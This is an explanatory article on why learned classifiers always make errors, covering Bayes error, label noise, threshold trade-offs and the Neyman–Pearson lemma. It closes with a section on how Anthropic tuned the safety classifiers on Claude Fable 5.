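# Why learned classifiers always make some errors, and why the effects of changing them are hard to predict

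## How a learned classifier works and the two ways it errs

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail, and a moderation system sorts comments into harmful and harmless ones. Programmers can write such a rule by hand, but the builders of a learned classifier instead fit an adjustable mathematical function to examples whose class they already know. As a result, the classifier accepts some inputs it should reject and rejects some it should accept, and its builders find it hard to predict how it will treat a particular new input or which of its answers will change when they alter it.

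### From labelled examples to a score

A classifier learns from labelled examples, each an input paired with its class. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of harmful-comment detection, has a typical set-up. It used Civil Comments, a public collection of comments from 50 news websites in which every comment has a toxicity score, and labelled a comment toxic if its score was 0.5 or higher. It used 20,000 comments for training, 4,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing. Every error rate measured later counts disagreements with these labels, so a classifier that calls a comment scored 0.49 toxic, or one scored 0.50 harmless, has made an error by definition.

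A learned classifier uses a function with parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) describe an early and very simple example, the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. The machine read images of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 photosensors. It multiplied each reading by its own parameter, added the products, and put the image in one class if the sum was positive and in the other if it was not. Whenever the machine misclassified an image, the training procedure adjusted the parameters slightly. Today's neural networks stack many layers of such sums and have far more parameters, but their builders still set the values by repeated small corrections.

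The corrections need a measure of how wrong an answer is. This measure is the loss, a number computed from the classifier's answer and the label. For classification a common choice, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives as a standard example, is the cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. If a message is harmful and the classifier gives "harmful" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30, so confident mistakes weigh most. Training is the process of making the loss on the examples small. In the most widely used family of methods, a single step runs as follows. The program picks an example at random, works out how the loss on that example would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

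$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla loss(f_{w_t}(x_i), y_i),$$

where $w_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $f_{w_t}(x_i)$ for the classifier's answer to the example $x_i$, $y_i$ for its label, $\nabla$ for the slopes of the loss with respect to the parameters, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The program repeats this many times over.

Training lowers a smoother loss instead of the number of mistakes because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every answer the same, so the number of mistakes doesn't show which way to adjust them. Hardt and Recht therefore call these smoother losses surrogates. Lowering the surrogate generally reduces the number of mistakes too, but the procedure isn't designed to correct any particular mistake.

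A classifier gives each new input a score, which is higher the more the input resembles the class sought. It flags inputs that score above a threshold. Training does not settle where the threshold should be, so people have to choose it, and their choice determines how many errors of each kind the classifier makes. In an example from *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of a Google online course, two emails have spam scores of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares toxicity classifiers, including one trained on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, with a usual threshold of 0.6, and one trained on Civil Comments, with a usual threshold of 0.5.

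Builders also keep some labelled examples, called the test set, out of training and use them to estimate the error rate. Performance on the training examples is a poor guide to performance on new inputs. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, considers a rule that gives every input the label of the most similar training example. This rule makes no errors on the training set, since the example most similar to a training input is that input itself, but it usually makes many on new inputs. Builders often also keep a third set of examples, the validation set, for choosing between candidate classifiers. The choice favours whichever candidate happened to do well on those examples, so the winner's error rate there tends to look better than it is. The final estimate therefore needs examples that were used for neither training nor choosing.

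### The difference from a hand-written rule

Suppose a programmer writes a filter that flags every message containing the words "I will find you". It will flag "I will find you a seat near the front" and miss most threats. But when a user complains about the message with the seat, the programmer can find the line of code responsible, add an exception, and work out from the exception's wording which other messages it will affect. The expert systems that artificial intelligence researchers built in the decades before machine learning took over consisted of hard-coded rules like this one. Hardt and Recht credit these systems with significant industrial impact but fault them for leaving little room to adapt to new information. Tracing an answer becomes laborious when thousands of rules interact, but each rule still has an author who wrote it for a reason.

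A learned filter has no line about seats. It computes that message's score from parameters that it also uses for other messages. Training set each parameter through a long series of small corrections on examples, hardly any of which were about seats. Hardt and Recht point out that even for the Perceptron, a correction that makes the rule less wrong on one example can introduce errors on others. Anyone who has the parameters can calculate any message's score, but the calculation doesn't include a reason that a person could read, check or amend, and it has no obvious place to write the exception.

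### A filter for harmful messages

Take a filter that scores the messages on some platform and flags those it places in the harmful class. Training has finished. The scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 0, and the scores of harmful messages follow a bell curve centred on 3. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, which means that about 68% of the scores in each group lie within 1 of the centre and about 95% within 2. In the usual notation,

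$$\text{score} \mid \text{harmless} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad \text{score} \mid \text{harmful} \sim \mathcal{N}(3,1).$$

Hardt and Recht use the same pair of curves with an adjustable gap between the centres. With a gap of 10 the two groups hardly ever get mixed up; with a gap near 0 the scores are almost worthless. A gap of 3 describes a filter that is decent and visibly imperfect. The curves overlap, so no threshold puts all harmful messages on one side and all harmless ones on the other. (The lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with the given input features is the Bayes error, and it is seldom zero.)

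Real scores rarely follow such tidy curves, and many classifiers report them on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the scale doesn't affect which messages the filter flags, as long as the scores stay in the same order and the threshold is converted in the same way.

The example also needs values for the base rate and the threshold. The base rate is the share of all inputs that truly belong to the class the classifier is meant to detect. It tends to be low for harmful content. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), which draws on posts from the social network Bluesky, describes harmful posts as sparse within largely benign traffic. We assume a base rate of 1% here and, for now, a threshold of 2.

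The base rate and the two curves together make up a distribution, which gives the probabilities with which inputs and their true classes occur. The distribution is known here because it is stipulated, but the builders of a real filter never know theirs. In the standard setting that Seldin describes, all examples, both in training and in later use, come independently from one fixed but unknown distribution, and the builders have only a sample from it. That the distribution stays fixed is also an assumption. People on a platform change what they write about and how they write it, and when the inputs in use differ in this way from those used in training or testing, the difference is called distribution shift.

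### Four counts and the rates that come from them

Of the curve around 0, about 2.3% lies above the threshold of 2. Of the curve around 3, about 15.9% lies below it. For 100,000 messages, 1,000 of them harmful, that gives the following counts on average (any actual batch would deviate a little by chance):

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 841 (true positives) | 2,252 (false positives) | 3,093 |
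| Not flagged | 159 (false negatives) | 96,748 (true negatives) | 96,907 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

A false positive is an input that the classifier flags although it does not belong to the class sought. A false negative is an input that belongs to the class sought and that the classifier fails to flag. The words come from disease testing, according to the textbook chapter *From Probabilities to Classification*, which is why "positive" can mean something as unwelcome as a threat. All the usual measures are ratios of these counts:

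| Measure | Calculation | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | harmful messages ÷ all messages | 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ all harmless messages | 2,252 ÷ 99,000 = 2.3% |
| False negative rate | false negatives ÷ all harmful messages | 159 ÷ 1,000 = 15.9% |
| Precision | true positives ÷ all flagged messages | 841 ÷ 3,093 = 27% |
| Overall error rate | false positives and false negatives ÷ all messages | 2,411 ÷ 100,000 = 2.4% |

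Many papers report the complements of these figures. Accuracy is 100% minus the overall error rate, and the true positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is 100% minus the false negative rate.

The denominators cause most of the confusion. A false positive rate of 2.3% sounds as though 2.3% of the flags were wrong. In fact 73% of them are, because the filter goes wrong on a small share of a very large group, and that small share still outnumbers the harmful messages it catches. Precision therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the filter. With $\pi$ for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and TPR for the true positive rate,

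$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

The same filter, with the same curves and threshold, would have a precision of 80% instead of 27% on a platform where 10% of messages are harmful. The increase comes entirely from the higher share of harmful messages.

The overall error rate also depends on the base rate. It equals $\pi$ times the false negative rate plus $(1-\pi)$ times the false positive rate, an average weighted by the size of each group. When one group is tiny, errors on it barely affect the total. Google gives the example of a model that never flags anything. If the class sought makes up 1% of inputs, this model is right 99% of the time but useless. Its overall error rate would be 1%, lower than the message filter's 2.4%, even though the filter catches 841 harmful messages and this model catches none.

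Another reason to keep the two kinds of error apart is that they rarely do equal harm. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a needless visit from the fire brigade costs 2,000. A single error rate gives a missed fire that destroys the house the same weight as a false alarm.

### Training runs, seeds and edits

A training run is one execution of the training procedure. Chance affects its result in at least two ways. First, the training examples are a random sample, and a different sample would have produced different parameters. The resulting classifier is therefore random too, as *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) states formally. Second, the procedure makes random choices, such as which example to use at each step. A computer generates these choices from a starting number called the seed. With the same data,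 settings and seed, a program should in principle make the same choices again. With a new seed, it uses the examples in a different order and may end with different parameters. The message filter, with its two curves and its threshold, is the result of one such run.

An edit is a deliberate change to the data, the labels, the architecture (the form of the function that turns an input into a score), the training settings or the threshold. The platform's engineers might add 500 labelled messages about self-harm, correct some labels they now think are wrong, switch to a larger network, train for longer, or raise the threshold from 2 to 2.5. The effect of raising the threshold is easy to predict because every score stays the same. Only messages that score between 2 and 2.5 are affected, and the filter now lets them through instead of flagging them. The other edits all require retraining, which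 can change every parameter and therefore the score of any message, including messages that have nothing to do with self-harm.

Unlike the programmer of the hand-written rule, the engineers can't read code to find out how the filter will treat a message nobody has sent yet, or what a given edit changed. The false positive rate of 2.3% is an average over all harmless messages, so they can't use it to determine whether the filter will flag the one about the seat. If the filter flagged that message last week and lets it through today, after an edit and a new training run, the cause may be the 500 added messages or the new seed.

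## Error that remains when the classes overlap

Even if the engineers knew the distribution exactly, their filter would make mistakes, because messages that have the same values for every feature the filter uses can belong to different classes. The error rate that would remain is called the Bayes error.

### The lowest error rate any rule can reach

A classifier gives the same input the same answer every time. Suppose the text "I will find you" reaches the platform 100 times, 30 times as a threat and 70 times as a joke or a promise between friends. A filter that sees only the text has to flag all 100 or none of them. Flagging them produces 70 false positives and letting them through produces 30 false negatives, so even the better choice is wrong 30% of the time.

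The same reasoning works for every input. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that an input $x$ belongs to class 1, the class sought. Flagging $x$ is wrong with probability $1-p(x)$, and not flagging it is wrong with probability $p(x)$. The best answer is therefore wrong with probability $\min(p(x), 1-p(x))$, and the average of this over all inputs is the Bayes error:

$$\text{Bayes error} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\min(p(x),\, 1-p(x))\right].$$

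The rule with the lowest possible error flags an input whenever $p(x)$ is above one half. Tossing a coin for difficult inputs doesn't help, because its error at $x$ is a weighted average of $p(x)$ and $1-p(x)$, which can't be lower than the smaller of the two. A rule that gives the opposite answer at $x$ adds $|2p(x)-1|$ to the error there, which is 0.9 when $p(x)$ is 0.95 but only 0.02 when $p(x)$ is 0.51.

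Because the derivation doesn't depend on how the rule was made, the limit applies equally to a neural network, a hand-written filter and a human moderator if they all work from the same information about each message.

### The filter with one score and with two

Take the message filter again, this time with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages. (Unequal base rates move the best threshold, as the next section explains.) Dividing the height of one bell curve by the height of the other gives the probability that a message with score $s$ is harmful:

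$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(3s-4.5)}}.$$

The probability that a message is harmful is about 1% at a score of 0, 50% at 1.5, 82% at 2 and 99% at 3. The best threshold is therefore 1.5, halfway between the two centres. At this threshold, the filter misclassifies 6.7% of harmful messages and 6.7% of harmless ones, the share of each curve that lies on the wrong side. The average error would be 9.1% with the earlier threshold of 2, and no threshold brings it below 6.7%.

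Now the engineers add a second score, computed from the sender's earlier messages. Assume it follows the same two curves and is independent of the first score within each class. The best rule adds the two scores and flags a message if the sum is above 3. The centres of the sums are 0 and 6, twice as far apart as before, while the standard deviation grows only from 1 to about 1.41. The threshold is now 2.12 standard deviations from each centre instead of 1.5, so the minimum error falls to about 1.7%. A third score of the same kind would reduce it to 0.5%.

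How much a second score lowers the minimum error depends heavily on whether it is independent of the first. A copy of the first score would leave the minimum at 6.7%, and a score with a correlation of 0.5 with the first within each class would lower it only to 4.2%.

The Bayes error thus depends on both the task and the features, which are the pieces of information the classifier receives about each input. Textbooks often call it irreducible, but *JUCAL* (2026) explains that this is true only in the sense that more examples of the same kind don't reduce it. Measuring additional features can. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates this with two classes that overlap on one feature and separate completely once a second is added. It also notes that a rule with more features is harder to fit and needs more data. In theory an extra feature can never raise the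 Bayes error, because the best rule could ignore it, but a classifier trained on limited data may well get worse.

Even the 6.7% applies only to rules that use the first score alone. The text of a message contains more information than the number the filter computes from it, so a better filter might separate the classes further using the same text.

### Missing information, chance and disagreement

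Moderation filters often lack the conversation around a message. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) took 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, whose original annotators had not seen the post being replied to, and showed new annotators both posts. The toxicity score usually stayed the same, and where it changed, it mostly went down. Other evidence on the direction is mixed. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which the conversation changed 5% of 250 labels, mostly from non-toxic to toxic, whereas the corrections in its own data mostly went the other way. Context seems to settle a minority of cases, and a filter that reads one message at a time will get some of those wrong however well its builders train it.

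Overlap can also come from chance. Whether an unstable atom decays within the next hour is random as far as physicists can tell, so no extra measurement would help to predict it. Everyday cases are less clear. A lender may want to predict which borrowers will repay, but some will fail to repay because of an accident next year, which could be called either chance or information nobody has yet. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* acknowledges that the same uncertainty can count as randomness in one model and as lack of knowledge in another. The builders mainly need to know whether they could obtain a feature that would help.

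For harmful content, much of the overlap comes from people disagreeing about the label. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) collects agreement figures from earlier studies, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.5 among annotators of Wikipedia talk pages and only 0.38 among researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech, so training annotators doesn't obviously solve the problem.

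Annotators can disagree about a comment even when they see its context. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages annotate just under 3,000 Reddit comments with the preceding comments in view. The annotators still disagreed, and when the researchers examined the apparent disagreements, they found that many were defensible alternative readings of the same comment.

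For such messages $p(x)$ is the share of possible annotators who would call the message harmful, so it depends on who is in the pool. The usual remedy is a majority vote, which *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) criticises for treating real differences of view as noise. Voting does make labels more predictable. Suppose 40% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic, and the builders label it toxic if at least half of a panel does. They would label it toxic 37% of the time with a randomly chosen panel of ten, but only about 3% of the time with a panel of 100. With a large enough panel the label is practically fixed and the Bayes error approaches zero, even though 40% of the annotators still think the label is wrong.

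### Wrong labels in the training set and in the test set

Annotators sometimes mislabel a comment because they misread it or click the wrong button. A wrong label in the training set can change the classifier, while one in the test set only distorts the measurement of its error rate.

Random mistakes in the training labels usually do less damage than systematic ones. If annotators flip 10% of labels at random, an input that belongs to class 1 with probability $p(x)$ receives that label with probability $0.1 + 0.8\,p(x)$. This is above one half exactly when $p(x)$ is, so the best answer to every input stays the same, and with enough examples the flips average out. But if annotators make a systematic mistake, such as regularly marking friendly insults in some dialect as harmful, more examples from the same annotators make the classifier reproduce the mistake more reliably.

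Even random labeling mistakes in the test set directly affect the measured error rate. If 3% of the test labels are flipped at random, the filter with a true error rate of 6.7% will have a measured error rate of $0.067 \times 0.97 + 0.933 \times 0.03$, or 9.3%, and a perfect classifier will have one of 3%. Systematic mistakes that occur in both the training and test sets are harder to notice, because a classifier that has learned them is marked correct when it repeats them.

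*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports that on average at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong across ten widely used data sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels based on a trained model's predictions. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged label, or a sample of them in the two largest sets with many flagged labels. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The true figure is probably higher, since nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag. The rate was 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 2.9% for the film reviews of IMDB and about 6% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

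The breakdown shows how hard it is to separate mistakes from disagreement. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels counted as wrong, workers agreed on a replacement for 1,428. They thought that both the old label and the proposed one applied in 597 cases and that neither applied in 293, and they reached no majority on the other 598. In IMDB, they reached no majority on 552 of the 725 labels counted as wrong, so most of these labels belong to reviews that people read differently.

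Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of models on the two image benchmarks that Northcutt and colleagues studied closely. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, and matched the corrected labels less often. The larger models had apparently learned some of the annotators' systematic mistakes. In a data set with more such mistakes than ImageNet has, testing against the original labels could rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one.

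### Estimating the Bayes error from soft labels

The Bayes error depends on $p(x)$, which can't be determined from an ordinary data set. Long messages rarely recur word for word, so each has only one label, and one label doesn't show whether its probability was 0.6 or 1. An older method bounds the Bayes error using the rule from the previous section that copies the label of the most similar training example. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) cites Cover and Hart's 1967 result that, with unlimited data, this rule's error rate is at most twice the Bayes error. If the rule errs on 10% of inputs, the Bayes error is therefore at least 5%. This lower bound is not guaranteed with the limited data of a real project.

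Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed a much more direct method. They use soft labels, which give a probability for each class instead of naming one class. In practice a soft label is often the share of annotators who chose the class. The estimate is the average of the smaller share:

$$\widehat{\text{Bayes error}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(c_i,\, 1-c_i),$$

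where $c_i$ is the soft label of example $i$. If the shares for five messages are 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1, the smaller shares are 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the estimate is 12%. The method needs no classifier and not even the messages. If the soft labels equal the true probabilities, 10,000 of them put the estimate within 0.7 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability.

That condition rarely holds, and *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, May 2025), by the same group, is about what happens when it fails. It begins with how the number of annotators affects the estimate, which is too low on average when it is based on vote shares. If people are evenly split on a message, its true contribution is 0.5, but a single annotator always produces a share of 0 or 1 and therefore a contribution of 0. Two annotators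 agree by chance half the time, which gives 0.25 on average, and with 50 annotators the average is about 0.44. As annotators are added, the shortfall shrinks quickly for messages on which most people agree and slowly for evenly split ones.

The example is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs whose 10,000 test images have roughly 50 votes each, with the classes regrouped into animals and everything else. The earlier guarantee allowed the estimate to fall below the true Bayes error by up to 0.557, which rules nothing out because a Bayes error can't exceed 0.5. The new guarantee allows a shortfall of 0.00276, about 200 times smaller, but it is still unnecessary in this example. It assumes that the Bayes error is at most 0.0005, the error rate of a strong image classifier, and since the estimate can't be negative, it can't fall short by more than 0.0005 anyway. The result is more useful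 for tasks with a higher Bayes error.

A worse problem is that the votes may reflect a different task from the original labels. The original CIFAR-10 labels go back to searches for full-size pictures. The people whose votes were published separately as CIFAR-10H saw only versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and were less sure what the pictures showed. The resulting estimate of the Bayes error is higher than the 0.05% error rate of that strong classifier, which is impossible for a true Bayes error. Ishida and colleagues had already noticed such a conflict and got round it by scoring the classifier against labels drawn at random from the votes, which raised its error rate to the estimated Bayes error or slightly above. The estimate was reasonable for predicting what a person will say about a tiny picture, but wrong for the task that the original labels define.

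Ushio and colleagues show that even perfect calibration of the soft labels can leave the estimate of the Bayes error wrong. Calibration adjusts the labels so that, for example, 70% of the examples with a soft label of 0.7 belong to the class. If two classes of equal size don't overlap and every example has a soft label of 0.5, the labels are perfectly calibrated, because half of the examples belong to each class. But the estimated Bayes error is 50%, when the true value is zero. The estimate is wrong because it needs the right probability for each example, and calibration only makes the probabilities right on average over groups of examples.

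They therefore recommend isotonic calibration, which sorts the examples by soft label, takes one ordinary label for each, and finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that fits those labels best. If the original soft labels are distorted but still in the right order, the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of examples grows. With enough examples, the procedure can therefore correct for underconfident annotators who say 60% when they should say 90%, but not for annotators who rank the examples wrongly.

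For real data there is no true value to compare with, so the paper uses an indirect test called FeeBee. Replacing a share $\rho$ of the labels with coin tosses raises the Bayes error from $B$ to $\rho/2 + (1-\rho)B$. Since $B$ lies between zero and the error rate of a known classifier, each amount of added noise implies a range in which a good estimate should fall. The score measures how far the estimates stray outside that range, so lower is better. Ushio and colleagues compared ten versions of calibration, including two common alternatives, Platt scaling and beta calibration, that fit a curve of a fixed form:

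| Data set | Source of the soft labels | Isotonic | Platt | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 50 votes per image | 0.00307 | 0.00278 | 0.02396 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | several votes per image | 0.00240 | 0.00262 | 0.08796 |
| SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 100 votes per pair | 0.00292 | 0.00305 | 0.01392 |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 100 votes per pair | 0.00147 | 0.00154 | 0.00380 |
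| AbductiveNLI (short stories) | 100 votes per item | 0.00118 | 0.00081 | 0.05400 |
| ICLR 2017–2025 (32,829 papers) | reviewers' scores | 0.00013 | 0.00001 | 0.00012 |

Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling do well throughout, though Platt scaling has no theoretical guarantee. The tiny values in the last row, for the machine learning conference ICLR, are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers had no classifier for this case, so they used the error rate of a reviewer who rejects everything, which makes the permitted range very wide.

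Ishida and colleagues estimated the Bayes error for ICLR's decisions at 6.8% to 9.6%, depending on the year. Ushio and colleagues later interpreted this quantity as the error rate of the most competent possible reviewer. But the labels are the conference's decisions, so it measures how well the reviewers' average score predicts the decision, whether or not that decision was correct.

Soft labels taken from a classifier's own probabilities are even riskier. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (Khandale, 2026) varied a setting called temperature, which makes all of a classifier's probabilities more extreme or more moderate without changing any of its decisions. For one classifier of animals and artifacts, whose test error stayed at 1.45%, the estimated Bayes error ranged from 0.15% to 19%. Khandale also compared three sensible sources of probabilities for the same images,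 and got 1.7% from a single network, 2.0% from five networks combined and 1.2% from human votes. A published Bayes error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where its probabilities came from. It also gives little information about rare classes. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) has since extended the method to measures that suit them better.

### Tasks with a definite right answer

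Many tasks have a definite right answer, unlike the vague or unpredictable classes discussed so far. For example, a whole number is either prime or it isn't, so $p(x)$ is 0 or 1 for every number. The smaller of $p(x)$ and $1-p(x)$ is then always 0, so the Bayes error is 0.

The objection is correct, but it covers fewer tasks than it may seem to, because it applies only when the features determine the fact in question. The sender of "I will find you" knew whether it was a threat, but the text alone doesn't show whether it was. Someone who scribbles a digit has a particular one in mind, but a few scribbles could be either a 4 or a 9. Such cases can be very rare. Ishida and colleagues cite a classifier that errs on 0.21% of the MNIST test images, which leaves little room for overlap. Northcutt and colleagues found that 0.15% of the labels in the same test set are wrong, so at this level annotators'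 mistakes may matter as much as ambiguous handwriting.

Overlap causes no errors in tasks where the features determine the class, such as deciding whether a number is prime. A short hand-written program can do this without error. A classifier that learns the task from a few thousand labelled numbers will probably still misjudge many others, because many different rules fit the training examples but disagree about other numbers.

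## Trading false positives against false negatives

Engineers can't remove the errors that come from overlapping classes, but they can choose which kind of error the filter makes more often. If they raise the threshold, the filter flags fewer messages of both classes, so false positives become rarer and false negatives more common. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect.

### Moving the threshold

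For the message filter, with harmless scores centred on 0 and harmful scores centred on 3, the two rates change as follows:

| Threshold | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 25% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 54% |

As the threshold rises, each percentage point taken off the false positive rate adds more points to the false negative rate. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.33 lowers the false positive rate by 5.7 points and raises the false negative rate by 18. Raising it again to 3.09 lowers the false positive rate by only 0.9 points and raises the false negative rate by more than 28, because the threshold is moving through the range where the harmful curve is highest. Even so, if nearly all traffic is harmless, a 0.9-point reduction can mean many fewer messages wrongly flagged.

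The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It starts where the filter flags nothing and both rates are 0, and ends where the filter flags everything and both are 100%. The message filter's curve passes through a point with a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 75%, and another with a false positive rate of 6.7% and a true positive rate of 93.3%. A filter that flags messages at random has a diagonal line as its curve, because it flags the same share of both classes. Changing the threshold only moves a filter along its curve, so the engineers have to change the scores to get a different curve.

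People often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For the message filter, this is 98.3%. The area covers all thresholds, including many that no platform would use. If a platform can only tolerate a false positive rate of 0.1%, only the far left end of the curve matters, and a filter with a smaller area may do better there.

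### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

A single threshold is not the only way to use a score. The engineers could flag two separate ranges of scores, for instance, or flag some messages at random. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which rule is best. Write $f_1(x)$ for how often the input $x$ occurs among harmful messages and $f_0(x)$ for how often it occurs among harmless ones (for continuous scores, these are the heights of the two curves). The likelihood ratio is $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$. The lemma states that among all rules with a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$, none has a higher true positive rate than the rule that flags $x$ when

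$$\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} > k,$$

with $k$ set so that the false positive rate is exactly $\alpha$.

The reason is that $\alpha$ limits the total share of harmless messages the filter can flag. For a narrow range of scores, the likelihood ratio is the share of harmful messages in that range divided by the share of harmless ones. Flagging the ranges with the highest ratio first, and stopping when the limit is reached, therefore catches the most harmful messages. In the message filter with its threshold at 2.33, a range around 3 that contains 0.1% of harmless messages contains about 9% of harmful ones. If the engineers instead flagged a range around 2 with the same share of harmless messages, they would miss that 9% and catch another 0.45%.

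The general proof follows the same idea. Let $R(x)$ be 1 where the likelihood ratio rule flags $x$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $S(x)$ be the same for any competing rule. Then for every input

$$\big(R(x)-S(x)\big)\big(f_1(x)-k f_0(x)\big) \ge 0.$$

If the second factor is positive, $R(x)$ is 1, so the first factor can't be negative. If the second factor is negative, $R(x)$ is 0, so the first can't be positive. Adding this up over all inputs gives

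$$\text{TPR}_R - \text{TPR}_S \ge k\,(\text{FPR}_R - \text{FPR}_S) \ge 0,$$

where the last step holds because $R$ uses the whole budget and $S$ can't exceed it. (If the inputs come in lumps, so that no $k$ gives exactly $\alpha$, the best rule flags a random part of the inputs whose ratio is exactly $k$.)

For the message filter, the likelihood ratio is $e^{3s-4.5}$, which rises with the score $s$, so a threshold on the score is the best rule. However, the lemma only compares rules that use the same information, and it assumes both distributions are known. A real classifier may score some messages higher than others that are more likely to be harmful, which puts its ROC curve below the best one for its features. Someone also has to choose $\alpha$, because the lemma doesn't determine it.

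### Rare harmful messages and the cost of each error

The ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate, because each of its two rates is calculated within a single class. But the base rate matters greatly to the people who handle the flags, because it affects what share of them are false. Suppose a platform carries a million messages, of which 100 are harmful. For each threshold, the last column of the table shows how many false positives would have to be as bad as one false negative for that threshold to be the best choice.

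| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | False positives | Precision | False positives per false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93 | 66,800 | 0.14% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 84 | 22,700 | 0.37% | 2,200 |
| 2.33 | 75 | 9,900 | 0.75% | 830 |
| 3.09 | 46 | 1,000 | 4.4% | 85 |
| 4.57 | 6 | 2 | 71% | 1 |

At a threshold of 2.33, the filter catches 75 harmful messages and raises about 10,000 false alarms, although its false positive rate is only 1% and the area under its ROC curve is 98.3%.

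The threshold that gives the fewest total errors is 4.57. Harmless messages are 9,999 times as common as harmful ones here, so a message is more likely to be harmful than harmless only if its likelihood ratio exceeds 9,999. Solving $e^{3s-4.5} = 9{,}999$ gives $s \approx 4.57$. With this threshold the filter makes about 97 errors, compared with 100 for a filter that never flags anything, and it misses 94 of the 100 harmful messages. Minimising total errors produces a filter that flags almost nothing, because missing a harmful message and flagging a harmless one count as equally bad.

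To do better, the platform needs a cost for each kind of error. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false positive and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative. Flagging a message that is harmful with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and letting it through has one of $p\,c_{FN}$. The filter should flag it when the first is smaller. With a base rate of $\pi$, the best threshold for the message filter is

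$$t = 1.5 + \frac{1}{3}\ln\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FN}}\right).$$

Anyone who sets this platform's threshold at 2.33 implicitly counts one missed harmful message as equal to 830 false positives. In Seldin's fire alarm example, both costs are in kroner and the ratio is 1,500 to 1. Nobody has a comparable price for a threat that reaches its target, so platforms may set the threshold by how many messages they can review. If reviewers need a minute per flagged message and have 20 hours for each million messages, they can check 1,200 flags. The threshold then has to be about 3.05, and the filter catches 48 of the 100 harmful messages. This is the situation in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, with the limit set by reviewers' working hours.

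### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

The AI company Anthropic publicly made such a choice in 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a large language model that it considered capable of helping with serious cyberattacks and biological weapons. Separate, smaller AI systems classify requests to the model. When one detects a restricted topic, a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which the company calls a fallback.

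In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had tuned these classifiers conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, calling the approach "deliberately more conservative". The unequal harm of the two errors explains much of this caution. A false negative could in the worst case contribute to a catastrophe, while a false positive usually means a somewhat weaker answer. The fallback also matters, because an answer from Opus 4.8 is more useful to the user than a refusal, and less harmful false positives justify a lower threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 adds that the company put robustness and coverage first in order to launch sooner, and would work on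 precision afterwards.

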